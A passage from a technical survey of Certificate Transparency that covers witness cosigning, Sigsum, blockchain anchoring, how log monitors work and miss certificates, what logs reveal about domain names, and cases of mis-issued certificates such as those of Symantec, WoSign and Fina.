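3. The leader computes c = H(V || S), where H is a hash function and S is the statement to sign, and sends c and S down the tree.
4. Each witness checks S and computes rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ. The witnesses add these values together on the way up, and the leader receives the sum r.

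The combined signature is the pair (c, r). To check it, a client multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X, computes G^r · X^c, and hashes the result with S. If the signature is valid, the private keys cancel out and leave V, so the hash equals c. Every witness first has to prove that it knows its private key. Otherwise, a dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's key and then sign on that witness's behalf.

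If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them and the client leaves their keys out of the product. The signature takes less than 100 bytes when nearly all the witnesses sign. With 8,192 witnesses, it takes at most about 1.1 kilobytes, whereas that many separate signatures would take half a megabyte.

In tests with 8,192 witnesses and a 200-millisecond round trip between any two of them, a round took slightly over two seconds on average. The largest test had 33,825 witnesses. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. All the witnesses were programs on 32 machines in one laboratory, so the tests measured computing and communication overhead but could not establish whether thousands of organisations would keep their servers running.

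Syta and colleagues also added CoSi to Google's log software by changing about 315 lines of code, which took less than a week. They calculated that with more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 colluding witnesses could not create a split view.

### Sigsum and the Armored Witness

The witness groups in use today are far smaller than those in the CoSi tests, and under the C2SP specifications each witness produces a separate signature. Seven cosignatures take up 448 bytes with the older type, Ed25519, and about 17 kilobytes with the post-quantum type that C2SP recommends for new systems. The larger size matters little for a software download but a lot for a web connection.

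Sigsum, which launched in October 2021, provides logs for signed checksums of files, such as software releases. Its early design built a variant of witness cosigning into the log instead of relying on a separate gossip system to detect split views. Each proof of logging includes cosignatures, which the user's software checks against a policy that lists the accepted logs and witnesses and sets the number of cosignatures required.

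*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first built-in policy for production use. The policy has two logs, run by the Swedish companies Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, and three witnesses, run by the same two companies and Tillitis. The encryption program age uses this policy for its releases. Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent, so the witnesses are not fully independent. One of Sigsum's test policies requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, and under such a rule a single dishonest witness is enough for a split view.

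Replacing a witness can make old proofs fail. *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, by mchack-work, describes a customer who buys a genuine security device that fails verification because the witness that vouched for it has already shut down and left the verifier's list. Sigsum's built-in policies avoid this because the project never changes a published policy and gives each new one a new name. But users with different policies then have different lists of witnesses, which weakens the protection against split views.

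Google's TrustFabric team, which runs Google's certificate logs, tried to spread witnesses more widely with a small dedicated device, the Armored Witness. Barisani explains in *Armored Witness* that the project required new open-source hardware as well as software. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, reports that custodians had installed 15 of the devices, but acknowledges that they all rely on TrustFabric's reputation and so count as only one independent party.

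In January 2025, a developer on Sigsum's mailing list suggested requiring cosignatures from eight of the 15 devices. Niels Möller replied that an attacker who controlled the log would then need to compromise only one device (2k − n = 16 − 15 = 1). He still considered the rule a reasonable starting point, because the easiest attack was probably through the devices' software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one.

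### The public witness network in 2026

The public witness network maintains shared lists of logs, which witnesses can load automatically. A log's operator applies once to join a list instead of asking each witness separately. Most of the witnesses that use these lists are not yet ready for production:

| Operator | Witnesses running | Production witness |
|---|---|---|
| Google | One for development, one for staging | In preparation in April 2026 |
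| IPng | One for testing, one for staging | Under construction in November 2026, with no launch date |
| Geomys | One for staging | None announced |

Staging witnesses are for trying out software under realistic conditions. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users are fairly likely to encounter bugs. The witness runs on the same machine as Geomys' production certificate logs and keeps its keys in software. If it cosigned those logs, an intruder on that machine could control both a log and one of its witnesses.

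Storage and computing are probably not the main expense of running a witness. IPng tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. A production witness needs protected keys and staff who respond to failures at any hour. IPng offers its witnesses as a courtesy and on a best-effort basis, though it has promised to support them until December 2029. Mullvad pays for Glasklar's work on Sigsum, according to Sigsum's *About*, and Google invites log operators who want guaranteed service to discuss it with the team. If log operators paid their own witnesses, that would solve the funding problem, but it would give the witnesses a reason not to offend them.

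Whoever writes the client's policy chooses the witnesses. The Sigsum project does this for its built-in policies, and a browser's maker would do it for the browser. This gives the witnesses some power over the log. If clients require cosignatures from seven of ten witnesses, any four can stop it. To limit this power, Syta and colleagues suggest that device makers require many cosignatures for automatic updates but few or none when the owner unlocks the device and starts the installation by hand. Witnesses could then cause inconvenience but could not extort the maker.

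### Why browsers do not yet require cosignatures

Chrome's current policy and the SCT rules of Safari and Firefox count SCTs and log operators, not cosignatures. Witnesses sign checkpoints, not SCTs, so to check cosignatures a browser would also need a cosigned checkpoint and an inclusion proof, which few sites could supply. Syta and colleagues considered having witnesses cosign every SCT, but thought this could require too much communication for a busy log.

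Merkle Tree Certificates already include both an inclusion proof and cosignatures. *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, a post introducing the design, says that cosigners will take over the role of today's logs. In its tests, Chrome requires at least two cosignatures on a full-size certificate, one from the CA and one from a mirror that Chrome recognises. A mirror is a cosigner that also copies the log's entries, so unlike an ordinary witness, it would still have them if the operator withheld them after the checkpoint was cosigned.

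Requiring only one mirror does not prevent a split view, because a dishonest CA could give two honest mirrors different versions of its log. But each mirror would have a copy of the version it signed, so a monitor that read every mirror would find the false certificate. To hide it, the CA would need one dishonest mirror. Under the SCT rules, a dishonest CA needs two log operators to cooperate, though a CA that runs its own logs, such as DigiCert or Sectigo, would need only one accomplice.

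A Chrome presentation lists a stricter and a looser rule that Chrome's team had considered. The stricter rule would require two outside mirrors, which would match the present policy, and the looser one would require only Chrome's own cosignature. The looser rule would give the smallest certificates, but nobody outside Google would have to keep a mirror. For the first launch, Google plans to invite only log operators that had a usable log in Chrome before 1 February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

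### Anchoring a log in a blockchain

An operator can also publish the hash of each checkpoint in a blockchain, a public ledger whose participants agree on a single order of transactions. This is called anchoring. Anyone who accepts the same blockchain sees the same hashes, so the operator can't show different hashes to different people.

The main advantage of using Bitcoin is that nobody has to choose the witnesses. Syta and colleagues point out that a witness group cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could join many times under false names. Bitcoin gives participants influence in proportion to their computing work, so joining under extra names adds no influence.

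A blockchain does not check consistency proofs. Bitcoin would accept hashes of two conflicting checkpoints as readily as hashes of two consistent ones, so clients would need a rule for which one counted. The log operator can give every anchor a single successor by making each anchoring transaction spend an output of the previous one, because Bitcoin lets only one transaction spend each output. Someone still has to check that each checkpoint extends the one before.

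Anchoring is also slower than witnessing. Witnesses can respond in seconds, but Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and cautious users wait for six blocks, or about an hour. The operator also pays a fee for each transaction. A client that checks anchors itself must follow the chain's block headers, which add about four megabytes a year, while a client that relies on witnesses needs only a list of their public keys.

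Browser makers already maintain lists of trusted CAs and logs, so a list of witnesses would be a small addition. Anchoring makes more sense for a log whose users cannot agree on whom to trust or will need evidence decades later. By then, a witness's old key may have leaked, and anyone who has it can backdate a cosignature. An operator can combine the two methods by collecting cosignatures for every checkpoint and anchoring one checkpoint a day.

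## Who reads the logs and what the logs reveal

Witnesses do not read a log's entries, so a false certificate goes unnoticed until a monitor finds it and the domain's owner realises it is false. Few owners read the logs themselves. A handful of companies read them on owners' behalf, but some of these services have missed certificates that were in the logs. Attackers read the logs too, because a new certificate often reveals the name of a new server.

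### How a monitor works

A monitoring service runs a program that repeats six steps:

1. Fetch each log's latest checkpoint. SSLMate does this every five minutes for every log.
2. Download the entries added since the previous checkpoint.
3. Hash the new entries, extend the tree and compare its top hash with the one in the checkpoint.
4. Parse each certificate and extract its domain names. They can appear in two fields, an older one for a single name and a newer one for a list.
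5. Add the names to an index, so that a search for the bookshop's domain also finds certificates for its mail server.
6. Compare the names with the subscribers' domains, and email the owner of any that match.

The logs took in 10.94 billion certificates in the first quarter of 2026, or about 120 million a day, according to Cloudflare figures quoted in TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The total probably counts certificates more than once when they appear in several logs. One log, Sectigo's Tiger2026h2, was growing by 428,477 entries an hour when Cloudflare Radar measured it. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that 50 logs together received 7.8 million entries a day in the second half of 2018.

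Downloading this much data is manageable. At Tuscolo's compressed size of about 900 bytes per entry, 120 million entries a day come to about 110 gigabytes. At the 5.9 kilobytes per entry that Li and colleagues measured in 2018, the daily total would be about 710 gigabytes, or a steady 66 megabits per second. Keeping everything searchable costs more. Ayer writes in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* that SSLMate has a 51-terabyte database with the contents of every log. At the Amazon list price that MerkleMap used in its protest, the storage alone would cost about $70,000 a year.

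A service that only sends alerts can discard every entry that matches no subscriber. CT Advisor, a free service that one developer ran for eight years, used one of Amazon's smallest servers and rarely strained it.

### Who runs the monitors and who pays

| Service | What it offers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | Free search | Sectigo |
| Cert Spotter | Alerts and search | SSLMate's customers, with some free searches |
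| Censys | Search, and monitoring for large organisations | Its customers, with some free searches |
| Cloudflare | Alerts through its customers' accounts | Cloudflare |
| Google's search page (closed May 2022) | Free search | Google |
| CT Advisor (closed 2023) | Free email alerts | Its developer |

Sectigo launched crt.sh in 2015, when the company was still called Comodo. It has promised in *Backlog on monitored logs ?* to keep the site free. Sectigo is a CA, so the site exposes Sectigo's own mistakes as well as its competitors'. Sectigo could not hide a certificate for long, because other services download the same entries.

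Google gives no reason for closing its search page. CT Advisor's developer explains in *Time to Shutdown CT Advisor* that Facebook, Censys and Report-URI had begun to offer monitoring, and that Cloudflare's alerts finally made the service unnecessary.

### Certificates that the monitors missed

Li and colleagues tested whether five services returned every valid certificate for a domain. They began with 102 certificates they had obtained for their own domains. Four services returned all of them within eight hours, but Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 about four weeks later.

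The researchers then searched for certificates for 6,000 websites. Nobody has a complete list of a popular site's certificates, so the researchers combined the five services' results and counted how many of those certificates each service lacked. This method underestimates the problem if all five services missed the same certificate. It can also overestimate the problem, because a service that correctly leaves out an irrelevant certificate appears to have missed one.

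Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, followed this with a program called a watcher, which queries several monitors and compares their answers. In early 2020 it searched six services for 3,996 domains every day for 52 days and collected 964,050 distinct certificates. The table gives the share that each service lacked in the two studies:

| Service | 2018, for the 1,000 most popular sites | 2020, on at least one day | 2020, on every day |
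|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | None |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| Cert Spotter | 47.1% | 32.2% | None |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Entrust | Not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

Results for small sites were more complete than these figures suggest. In the first study, the share of certificates missing for 1,000 sites from the lower half of the top million ranged from 0.2 per cent at Censys to 6.7 per cent at Google. Those sites had about eight certificates each, while the most popular sites had hundreds.

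In *Reliability of Monitors* (2023), a mailing-list discussion started by Leonardo Kimura, Ayer rejected the figure for Cert Spotter. He said the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results, counted certificates that browsers would not accept, and counted drafts as missing when Cert Spotter had returned the final certificate instead. According to Ayer, they could not name one valid certificate that Cert Spotter lacked.

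Ayer sells Cert Spotter, but the later study by Sun and colleagues largely supports him. They found no bugs in the service. Most of its gaps in 2020 came from searches that ended in an error message, so the user would at least have known that the search had failed. The rest came from processing delays.

Other services had faults that could have let an attacker hide a false certificate from searches by choosing its form. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, although domain names are not. A browser would have accepted a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", but a search for the same name in lowercase would not have found it. Censys failed to parse 91 per cent of certificates with name lists longer than 8,830 characters. Google's search had trouble with drafts that contained underscores. Facebook and Entrust refused searches for domains with country endings in non-Latin alphabets, such as the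 Russian .рф.

Facebook's worst fault was that it lost entries when it split the results for domains with many certificates into pages, which accounted for 592,902 of the certificates it missed. Facebook fixed this in September 2020 after the researchers reported it, but it also capped results at 10,000, oldest first, so a search for microsoft.com then returned only expired certificates. Google fixed the underscore fault but replied that its search page was not a monitor as the standard defines one and was unsuitable for deep security analysis.

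A less obvious weakness is that monitors can be slow to show new certificates. Most logs add entries within minutes, so the monitor's own delay largely determines how soon an owner can see a false certificate. In 2020, nearly all new certificates appeared within two days at Cert Spotter and Google, six days at crt.sh and 15 days at Censys. Entrust took 34 days to show 99 per cent of the new certificates that it found at all.

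These measurements are old, but crt.sh has since had longer delays. Its database became corrupted in December 2023, and *Data loss/corruption, but database recovery in progress* reports a backlog of about 357 million entries by the time Sectigo had restored it from a backup. In April 2025, crt.sh was about 90 million entries behind on one DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, while Cert Spotter had no backlog on that log (Stradling, 2025, *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*). In May 2026, Sectigo acknowledged in *Revamping crt.sh* that all the site's servers were constantly overloaded and that its database copies froze almost daily. It planned the site's first redesign since 2019.

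The logs cause some of these backlogs by limiting how fast anyone can read them. *Rate Limiting Issues with DigiCert CT Logs* (Le Bihan, 2025) describes a log that was growing by about 2,700 entries a minute. Each request returned at most 256 entries, so a monitor had to make 0.174 requests a second to keep up. DigiCert allowed between 0.15 and 0.18, which left a monitor that fell behind little or no room to catch up. In *Poor Availability of Sectigo Logs* (2025), Ayer reported that his company avoided backlogs on Sectigo's logs by sending its requests from four internet addresses, and argued that no monitor should have to do this. Static logs ease the problem because caches can serve their files.

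### Why few owners watch

Domain owners have little incentive to pay for monitoring because the benefits are spread over everyone who uses the web. A certificate authority that knows someone may be reading the logs has a reason to be careful with every domain, including those whose owners have never heard of Certificate Transparency. An owner who pays for a monitor adds a little to this deterrence but gains directly only if someone attacks their own domain, which is unlikely for a small shop. Free monitoring services therefore depend on volunteers or on companies that have other reasons to run them.

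Even people who sign up may stop reading. Email was the main difficulty for CT Advisor's developer. So many alerts bounced from dead addresses that he had to run a script repeatedly to disable those accounts. Other recipients reported the alerts as spam, although they had confirmed their subscription and every message had an unsubscribe link. He almost lost his account with Amazon's email service because of the complaints.

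An alert is also useful only to a reader who knows which certificates the organisation has authorised. Facebook's security team once received an alert about two fb.com certificates it knew nothing about, then found that another team had requested them, according to *Facebook built a tool to detect rogue SSL certificates*. At a smaller firm, the hosting company may order certificates without telling anyone. Every renewal produces another alert, so shorter certificate lifetimes will mean more alerts. Cloudflare, which sends such alerts to its customers, failed to notice mis-issued certificates for its own address, 1.1.1.1.

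A domain owner can reduce alerts about legitimate certificates by giving the monitoring software a list of the organisation's own keys, so that it reports only certificates for other keys, but someone has to keep that list complete. A company whose AI agents place thousands of orders a day would have the same problem, because a public record of an order helps only a reader who knows whether the company wanted it.

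### Proving that no alert is missing

A subscriber who hears nothing cannot tell whether no new certificate was issued or the monitor missed one. In the discussion Kimura started, Matt Palmer argued that customers should rely on their contract with the monitor. But a contract helps only after the customer discovers the failure, and users of free services rarely have a contract.

Li and colleagues suggested that CAs regularly issue test certificates and check whether the monitors report them. An owner's routine renewals can partly serve as such tests, since each one should trigger an alert. Either method could miss a fault that affects only unusual names.

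A stronger remedy is to have the log's operator commit to a sorted list. Dahlberg and Pulls, in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017), proposed an extension to the standard that works as follows:

1. The operator takes the entries added since the last checkpoint and sorts them by domain name, reading each name from the right. All names under one domain are then next to each other.
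2. It builds a second Merkle tree over the sorted list and puts that tree's top hash in the new checkpoint.
3. The monitor sends the subscriber every matching entry, together with the entries just before and just after them, and proofs of their positions.
4. The subscriber checks that the positions are consecutive and that the two outer entries belong to other domains.

Suppose the bookshop's domain is bookshop.example, and the sorted list contains example.bakery, example.bookshop, example.bookshop.mail and example.butcher. The monitor has to send both middle entries, because leaving one out would leave a gap in the positions. If the bookshop had no new certificates, the bakery and butcher entries would be adjacent, and proofs for those two entries would show that nothing lies between them, a short proof of absence that an ordinary log cannot give.

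The proofs are small. If each certificate had one name, an hour's growth in Tiger2026h2 would fit in a tree with 19 layers above the entries. The proofs for the two outer entries would then contain at most 38 hashes together, or about 1.2 kilobytes.

The operator could cheat by leaving a certificate out of the sorted tree, but anyone who downloads all the new entries can detect this by sorting them again. The subscriber therefore relies on at least one honest reader of the whole log instead of one particular monitor. The subscriber also needs some assurance, from gossip or witnesses, that this reader has seen the same checkpoint. The sorting rules would have to ignore capitalization, or a certificate like the one Entrust could not find would end up in a different part of the list.

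Neither the 2013 standard nor the Static CT API includes a sorted tree. Adding one would give operators extra work on every batch, mainly to benefit people who do not pay them. Operators would save some bandwidth if owners used the proofs instead of downloading whole logs, but few owners download whole logs now. Messaging services that log their users' keys do arrange the keys by user, under hidden indexes that keep outsiders from listing the users.

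In one variant from Treitz's 2026 analysis, a domain owner who finds a false certificate in use can test whether the monitor they hired reacted to it, and so whether to blame the monitor as well as the CA. Owners can also use the test to check a monitor at random or compare several. A watcher already allows such comparisons without any change to the logs. In the trial by Sun and colleagues, one round of searches took about 163 seconds and 1.2 megabytes of downloads per domain. Searches beyond the free allowance cost at least 4 cents each at Censys and about 0.2 cents at SSLMate.

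### What the logs give away

Many people read the logs only to collect domain names, not to look for mis-issued certificates. A certificate for staging.bookshop.example reveals that the shop has a test server, often before the server is ready for visitors.

The names in the logs can also reveal what software a company uses. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) counted the labels in front of registered domains in all the logs. It found 8.2 million names beginning with "cpanel", a common control panel for websites and a likely target for password attacks, and about 250,000 each beginning with "dev" and "test".

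The researchers then used the logs to guess domain names that were not in them. They took the subdomain labels that were common under a given ending, such as .tech, and put them in front of other domains with that ending, which gave 210.7 million candidates. Because some domains return a reply for any name, the researchers also tried random labels on the same domains. The candidates received 80.3 million replies and the random names 61.5 million, which suggests that about 18.8 million of the guesses were real. A large public list of domain names contained only 1.1 million of these.

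To find out who was watching the logs, Scheitle and colleagues obtained certificates in April 2018 for 11 domain names with 12 random characters each. They published the names only through the logs, so any visitor must have learned of them there, directly or indirectly. The first look-up of each name came between 73 seconds and a little over three minutes after its certificate appeared in a log. The first web connection usually came after one to two hours. One machine, on a network with a reputation for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 network ports, probably in search of a way in.

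Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis (2022) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Uninvited Guests*. They obtained 4,657 certificates over ten weeks from November 2021, again for names that nobody could guess. The servers received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 internet addresses. The first request came an average of 5.9 minutes after the certificate, and the fastest came after 12 seconds. Web visitors seem to have become much quicker since 2018, though the earlier experiment had only 11 names.

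Some of the names contained a well-known brand, others suggested vulnerable software, and the rest contained the names of fruits, vegetables or colours. Most visiting addresses contacted only the brand names, and nearly 80 per cent of visitors to that group sent a single request. The researchers think many of these were security companies looking for phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Visitors to the other groups returned more often and asked for login pages and configuration files. The team identified 105 malicious campaigns. Between 76 and 85 per cent of addresses in each group sent requests labelled as coming from an ordinary web browser, but the technical details of their connections matched a browser in only 2 to 12 per cent of cases.

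Fewer than 2 per cent of the addresses that followed the logs also scanned the servers by internet address alone. Hiding from ordinary scanners therefore does not protect a server whose name is in a log. Scheitle and colleagues also found that only Let's Encrypt's own checking system contacted the unlisted IPv6 addresses they had assigned to their 11 names.

Publishing the names also helps defenders. With simple searches of the logs, Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 names that seemed to imitate Apple, PayPal, Microsoft, Google or eBay. They reported the names to the companies and to emergency response teams.

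### Wildcards and redaction

An owner can keep server names out of the logs with a wildcard certificate. A certificate for *.bookshop.example is valid for staging.bookshop.example, mail.bookshop.example and any other name with one label in place of the asterisk, but the log shows only the wildcard name. Several servers often share the certificate's private key, so an intruder who steals it from the test server can also impersonate the shop's mail server. A company can also run a private CA for its internal servers. Browsers do not require private certificates to be in the public logs, but the company has to install its CA on every device that connects.

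Another defence was redaction, which hid some of the labels that make up a domain name. Symantec offered redaction as an option, and in 2016 it stopped several popular sites from working in Chrome. Symantec also ran a log called Deneb that hid the labels, and engineers drafted a standard that replaced each hidden label with a question mark. The 2021 version of the Certificate Transparency standard does not include redaction.

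Redaction makes the logs less useful for their main purpose. If the bookshop's monitor reports a certificate for ?.bookshop.example, the owner cannot tell whether it is for the test server or for a false login page, and a dishonest CA could deliberately redact the false certificate. Sun and colleagues found that the search services of Facebook and Google could not find certificates in which every name was redacted. Phishing would also be harder to detect, because many of the names that Scheitle and colleagues found imitate a brand in their first labels, which redaction would hide. A wildcard certificate hides the same labels, but the domain's owner at least knows that it covers every server one level below the domain, and can treat any unexpected one as an attack on all of them.

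## How mis-issued certificates were caught

Readers of the logs found the certificates that led browser makers to drop Symantec, once one of the largest CAs. They also helped prove that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had falsified dates. But they overlooked other certificates for months, including some that an eavesdropper was using. Most of the cases below involve tests and shortcuts by CAs or their partners. The case of the messaging service jabber.ru is the only one in which an attacker is known to have used the certificates, and it was not discovered through the logs.

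### Symantec's test certificates, 2015

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand owned by Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. The precertificate went into logs run by Google and DigiCert because it was for an extended-validation certificate, the type for which Chrome already expected SCTs. Google found it in the logs and announced the discovery on 18 September. In *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) traced it to internal testing at Symantec. The precertificate was valid for one day, and they had no reason to believe that users were at risk.

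Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers found several more in the logs within a few minutes. After another audit, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice to April 2009, so some of these certificates had gone unnoticed for years.

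Ordinary certificates did not yet have to be logged, and Sleevi thought logging them might have exposed the problem sooner. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, almost two years before it required this of other CAs. Google also asked Symantec to explain why its own audit had missed certificates that outsiders could easily find.

### Ayer's search and the 30,000 certificates, 2017

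On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer reported that he had searched the logs for certificates with "test" or "example" in the holder's details and found about 270 suspicious ones from several CAs. Some were for example.com, and Ayer confirmed that these were unauthorised, according to SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates*.

Symantec traced 127 of the certificates to CrossCert, a Korean partner that could check applicants and issue certificates in Symantec's name. Of these, 31 were still valid. The newest was a day old when Ayer published his list, and the oldest dated from before June 2012. Symantec revoked the 31 the next day.

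Symantec's internal controls had not stopped CrossCert from mis-issuing certificates. Medin (2017), writing for Symantec in *Symantec Response T*, explained that Symantec's software had flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers had approved overriding the flags. Symantec had no process for reviewing such overrides and relied on outside audits. All 127 certificates fell outside the period of CrossCert's latest audit. CrossCert had also narrowed that audit to save money, and the auditor's report did not mention the reduced scope.

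Browser makers then questioned Symantec for two months. In March, Google announced that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. The larger number came from Symantec's answers, not from the logs. Mozilla's record lists 127 confirmed cases. The others were more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from three other partners, and Symantec could not show that all of these partners had checked applicants properly. At one partner, Certsuperior, poorly trained staff issued certificates on an insecure network. Many of the 30,000 may have been correct, but nobody could tell from the logs, because a certificate looks the same whether or not anyone checked the applicant.

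Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages during 2018. By then Symantec had agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

### WoSign and StartCom, 2016

The WoSign inquiry began with a tip. In June 2015, Stephen Schrauger applied to WoSign for a free certificate for med.ucf.edu, part of a university's domain, and added www.ucf.edu by mistake. WoSign approved both, although he had shown control of only the first. To test the fault, he used his control of schrauger.github.io, the address of his own pages on the code-hosting site GitHub, to obtain a certificate for github.com.

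WoSign noticed the GitHub certificate the next day, because "github" was on its list of high-value names, and revoked it. But it did not look for the cause, according to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*. It fixed the fault two months later in an unrelated update, and eventually listed 33 affected certificates. The university certificate was still valid almost a year after Schrauger obtained it. WoSign had not told Mozilla about any of this. Google's inquiry began on 17 August 2016, when GitHub's security team reported the certificate, about 14 months after WoSign issued it (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*).

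The logs mattered more in the next part of the inquiry, which concerned SHA-1, an older hash function that had become insecure. CAs had to stop signing certificates with it by 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, but the CA sets that date itself.

Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, which drew on research by Thijs Alkemade of the security company Computest, identified 62 SHA-1 certificates with start dates on Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign issued other certificates of this kind almost entirely during office hours on working days, with a gap for lunch. The 62 were spread over all 24 hours, and it seemed unlikely that WoSign's staff had spent a whole Sunday approving them.

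The evidence was stronger for six of the 62 certificates because they contained SCTs, which a CA has to obtain before it signs the final certificate. Their SCTs were dated 10 to 28 days after the certificates' start dates, while the gap was never more than 51 hours in WoSign's other extended-validation certificates with SCTs. Three of the six had SCTs from January 2016, after the ban had begun. The six contained SCTs only because they were extended-validation certificates. For most of the others, the evidence remained circumstantial.

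WoSign blamed a software fault for the six certificates and maintained that it had issued nearly all the others in 2015. The PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, reports that WoSign later admitted to backdating 64 certificates.

WoSign had also concealed its purchase of StartCom, an Israeli CA. Company records showed that it had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015, through firms in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla's rules required CAs to disclose changes of ownership, but WoSign denied the purchase and later insisted that the two businesses were separate.

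Published certificates suggested otherwise. In December 2015, StartCom's serial numbers began to follow an odd pattern that WoSign's already had. StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. StartCom also issued a SHA-1 certificate to Tyro, an Australian payments company, with a start date of 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. The certificate first appeared in a log on 8 June 2016, the day after Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate expired. Mozilla concluded that StartCom had backdated it using WoSign's system. StartCom may not have logged the certificate itself, since Google's web crawler also submitted certificates it found in use.

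That autumn, Apple, Mozilla and Google announced that they would stop trusting new certificates from both companies. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) scheduled the removal of the companies' remaining certificates for January 2018.

### Distrust as a sanction

A browser maker can end a CA's business in public certificates by removing it from the list of trusted CAs, but this also breaks the websites of the CA's customers. A browser maker therefore can't act as quickly against a large CA. Chrome's team announced its sanction against WoSign and StartCom 11 weeks after GitHub's tip. For Symantec, 21 months passed between Ayer's search and the final stage of the sanction.

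In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates, and its certificates accounted for 42 per cent of the certificate checks in Firefox's usage data. Google argued that blocking all of Symantec's certificates at once would produce so many errors that users would learn to ignore security warnings. If only one browser blocked them, users would also tend to blame that browser.

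Google first proposed reducing the maximum lifetime Chrome would accept for Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine, over six releases. Browser makers eventually agreed on a simpler plan, which Google set out in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). From April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and from October 2018 it would reject almost all the rest. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the older group as the most at risk. June 2016 was also when Symantec had to start logging every certificate it issued.

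Some website owners objected in the public discussion of Google's proposal. One complained that Google was hurting more than 30,000 innocent bystanders to punish a CA, and another commenter doubted that any Symantec certificate would ever harm anyone. The reply was that a CA's customers depend entirely on its honesty and care, so nobody can rely on any of its certificates once it has lost trust. Symantec argued that it should recheck the doubtful certificates, and that CAs should revoke certificates only when they posed a clear security risk. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome pointed out that the industry's rules gave a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate it knew was improperly issued, even if the CA disagreed with the rule that had been broken.

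Most of the certificates were probably harmless, as the objectors said, but a browser cannot identify which. The staged plan also gave owners at least seven months to replace their certificates.

Browser makers reduced the disruption from WoSign's removal by rejecting only new certificates at first. But WoSign had backdated certificates before, so it might do so again to pass new ones off as old. Mozilla threatened to drop the company immediately and permanently if anyone found more backdating. Chrome accepted older certificates only if they met its SCT rules or belonged to known customers on a fixed list.

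Mozilla also proposed terms for WoSign's return. The company would have to wait at least a year, pass an audit and a review of its code, and include SCTs from two independent logs in every certificate. Mozilla also proposed to reject future audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, because that office had missed several of WoSign's faults.

### Fina and 1.1.1.1, 2024–2025

Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Cloudflare had authorised none of them. Fina said they were internal tests and that it had made an error when entering the address.

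The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. A post about them appeared on the programmers' forum Hacker News on 1 September. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its channel for security researchers and mishandled both. It reacted only on 3 September, to a message on a public mailing list. The same day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) identified three certificates that were still valid and the rules they appeared to break. Fina revoked them the next morning. It had already revoked the other nine, some within minutes of issue, without Cloudflare knowing about them.

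Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why the company missed the certificates. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare's filtering would have been too weak to pick out suspicious certificates from its many legitimate ones, and staff could not review them all by hand. Because so many alerts were about legitimate certificates, Cloudflare had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

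To impersonate the service, an attacker would have needed a certificate's private key and control of the connection of a victim whose device trusted Fina. Fina was on Microsoft's list of trusted CAs, but not on those of Chrome, Android, Apple or Mozilla. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged it has no reliable way to detect interception close to the user.

Cloudflare called the detection lucky because most DNS software does not require SCTs, so an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate. The industry's common rules would not have prevented this, since they still do not require CAs to log certificates (Ristić, 2026, *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*).

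### jabber.ru, 2023

In 2023, someone intercepted encrypted connections to jabber.ru, the largest Russian service for XMPP, an open messaging protocol. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) reports that the attacker had obtained several certificates for the service from Let's Encrypt and placed a hidden relay in front of jabber.ru's servers in Germany. An attacker in that position can usually pass a certificate authority's test of domain control by answering in the server's place.

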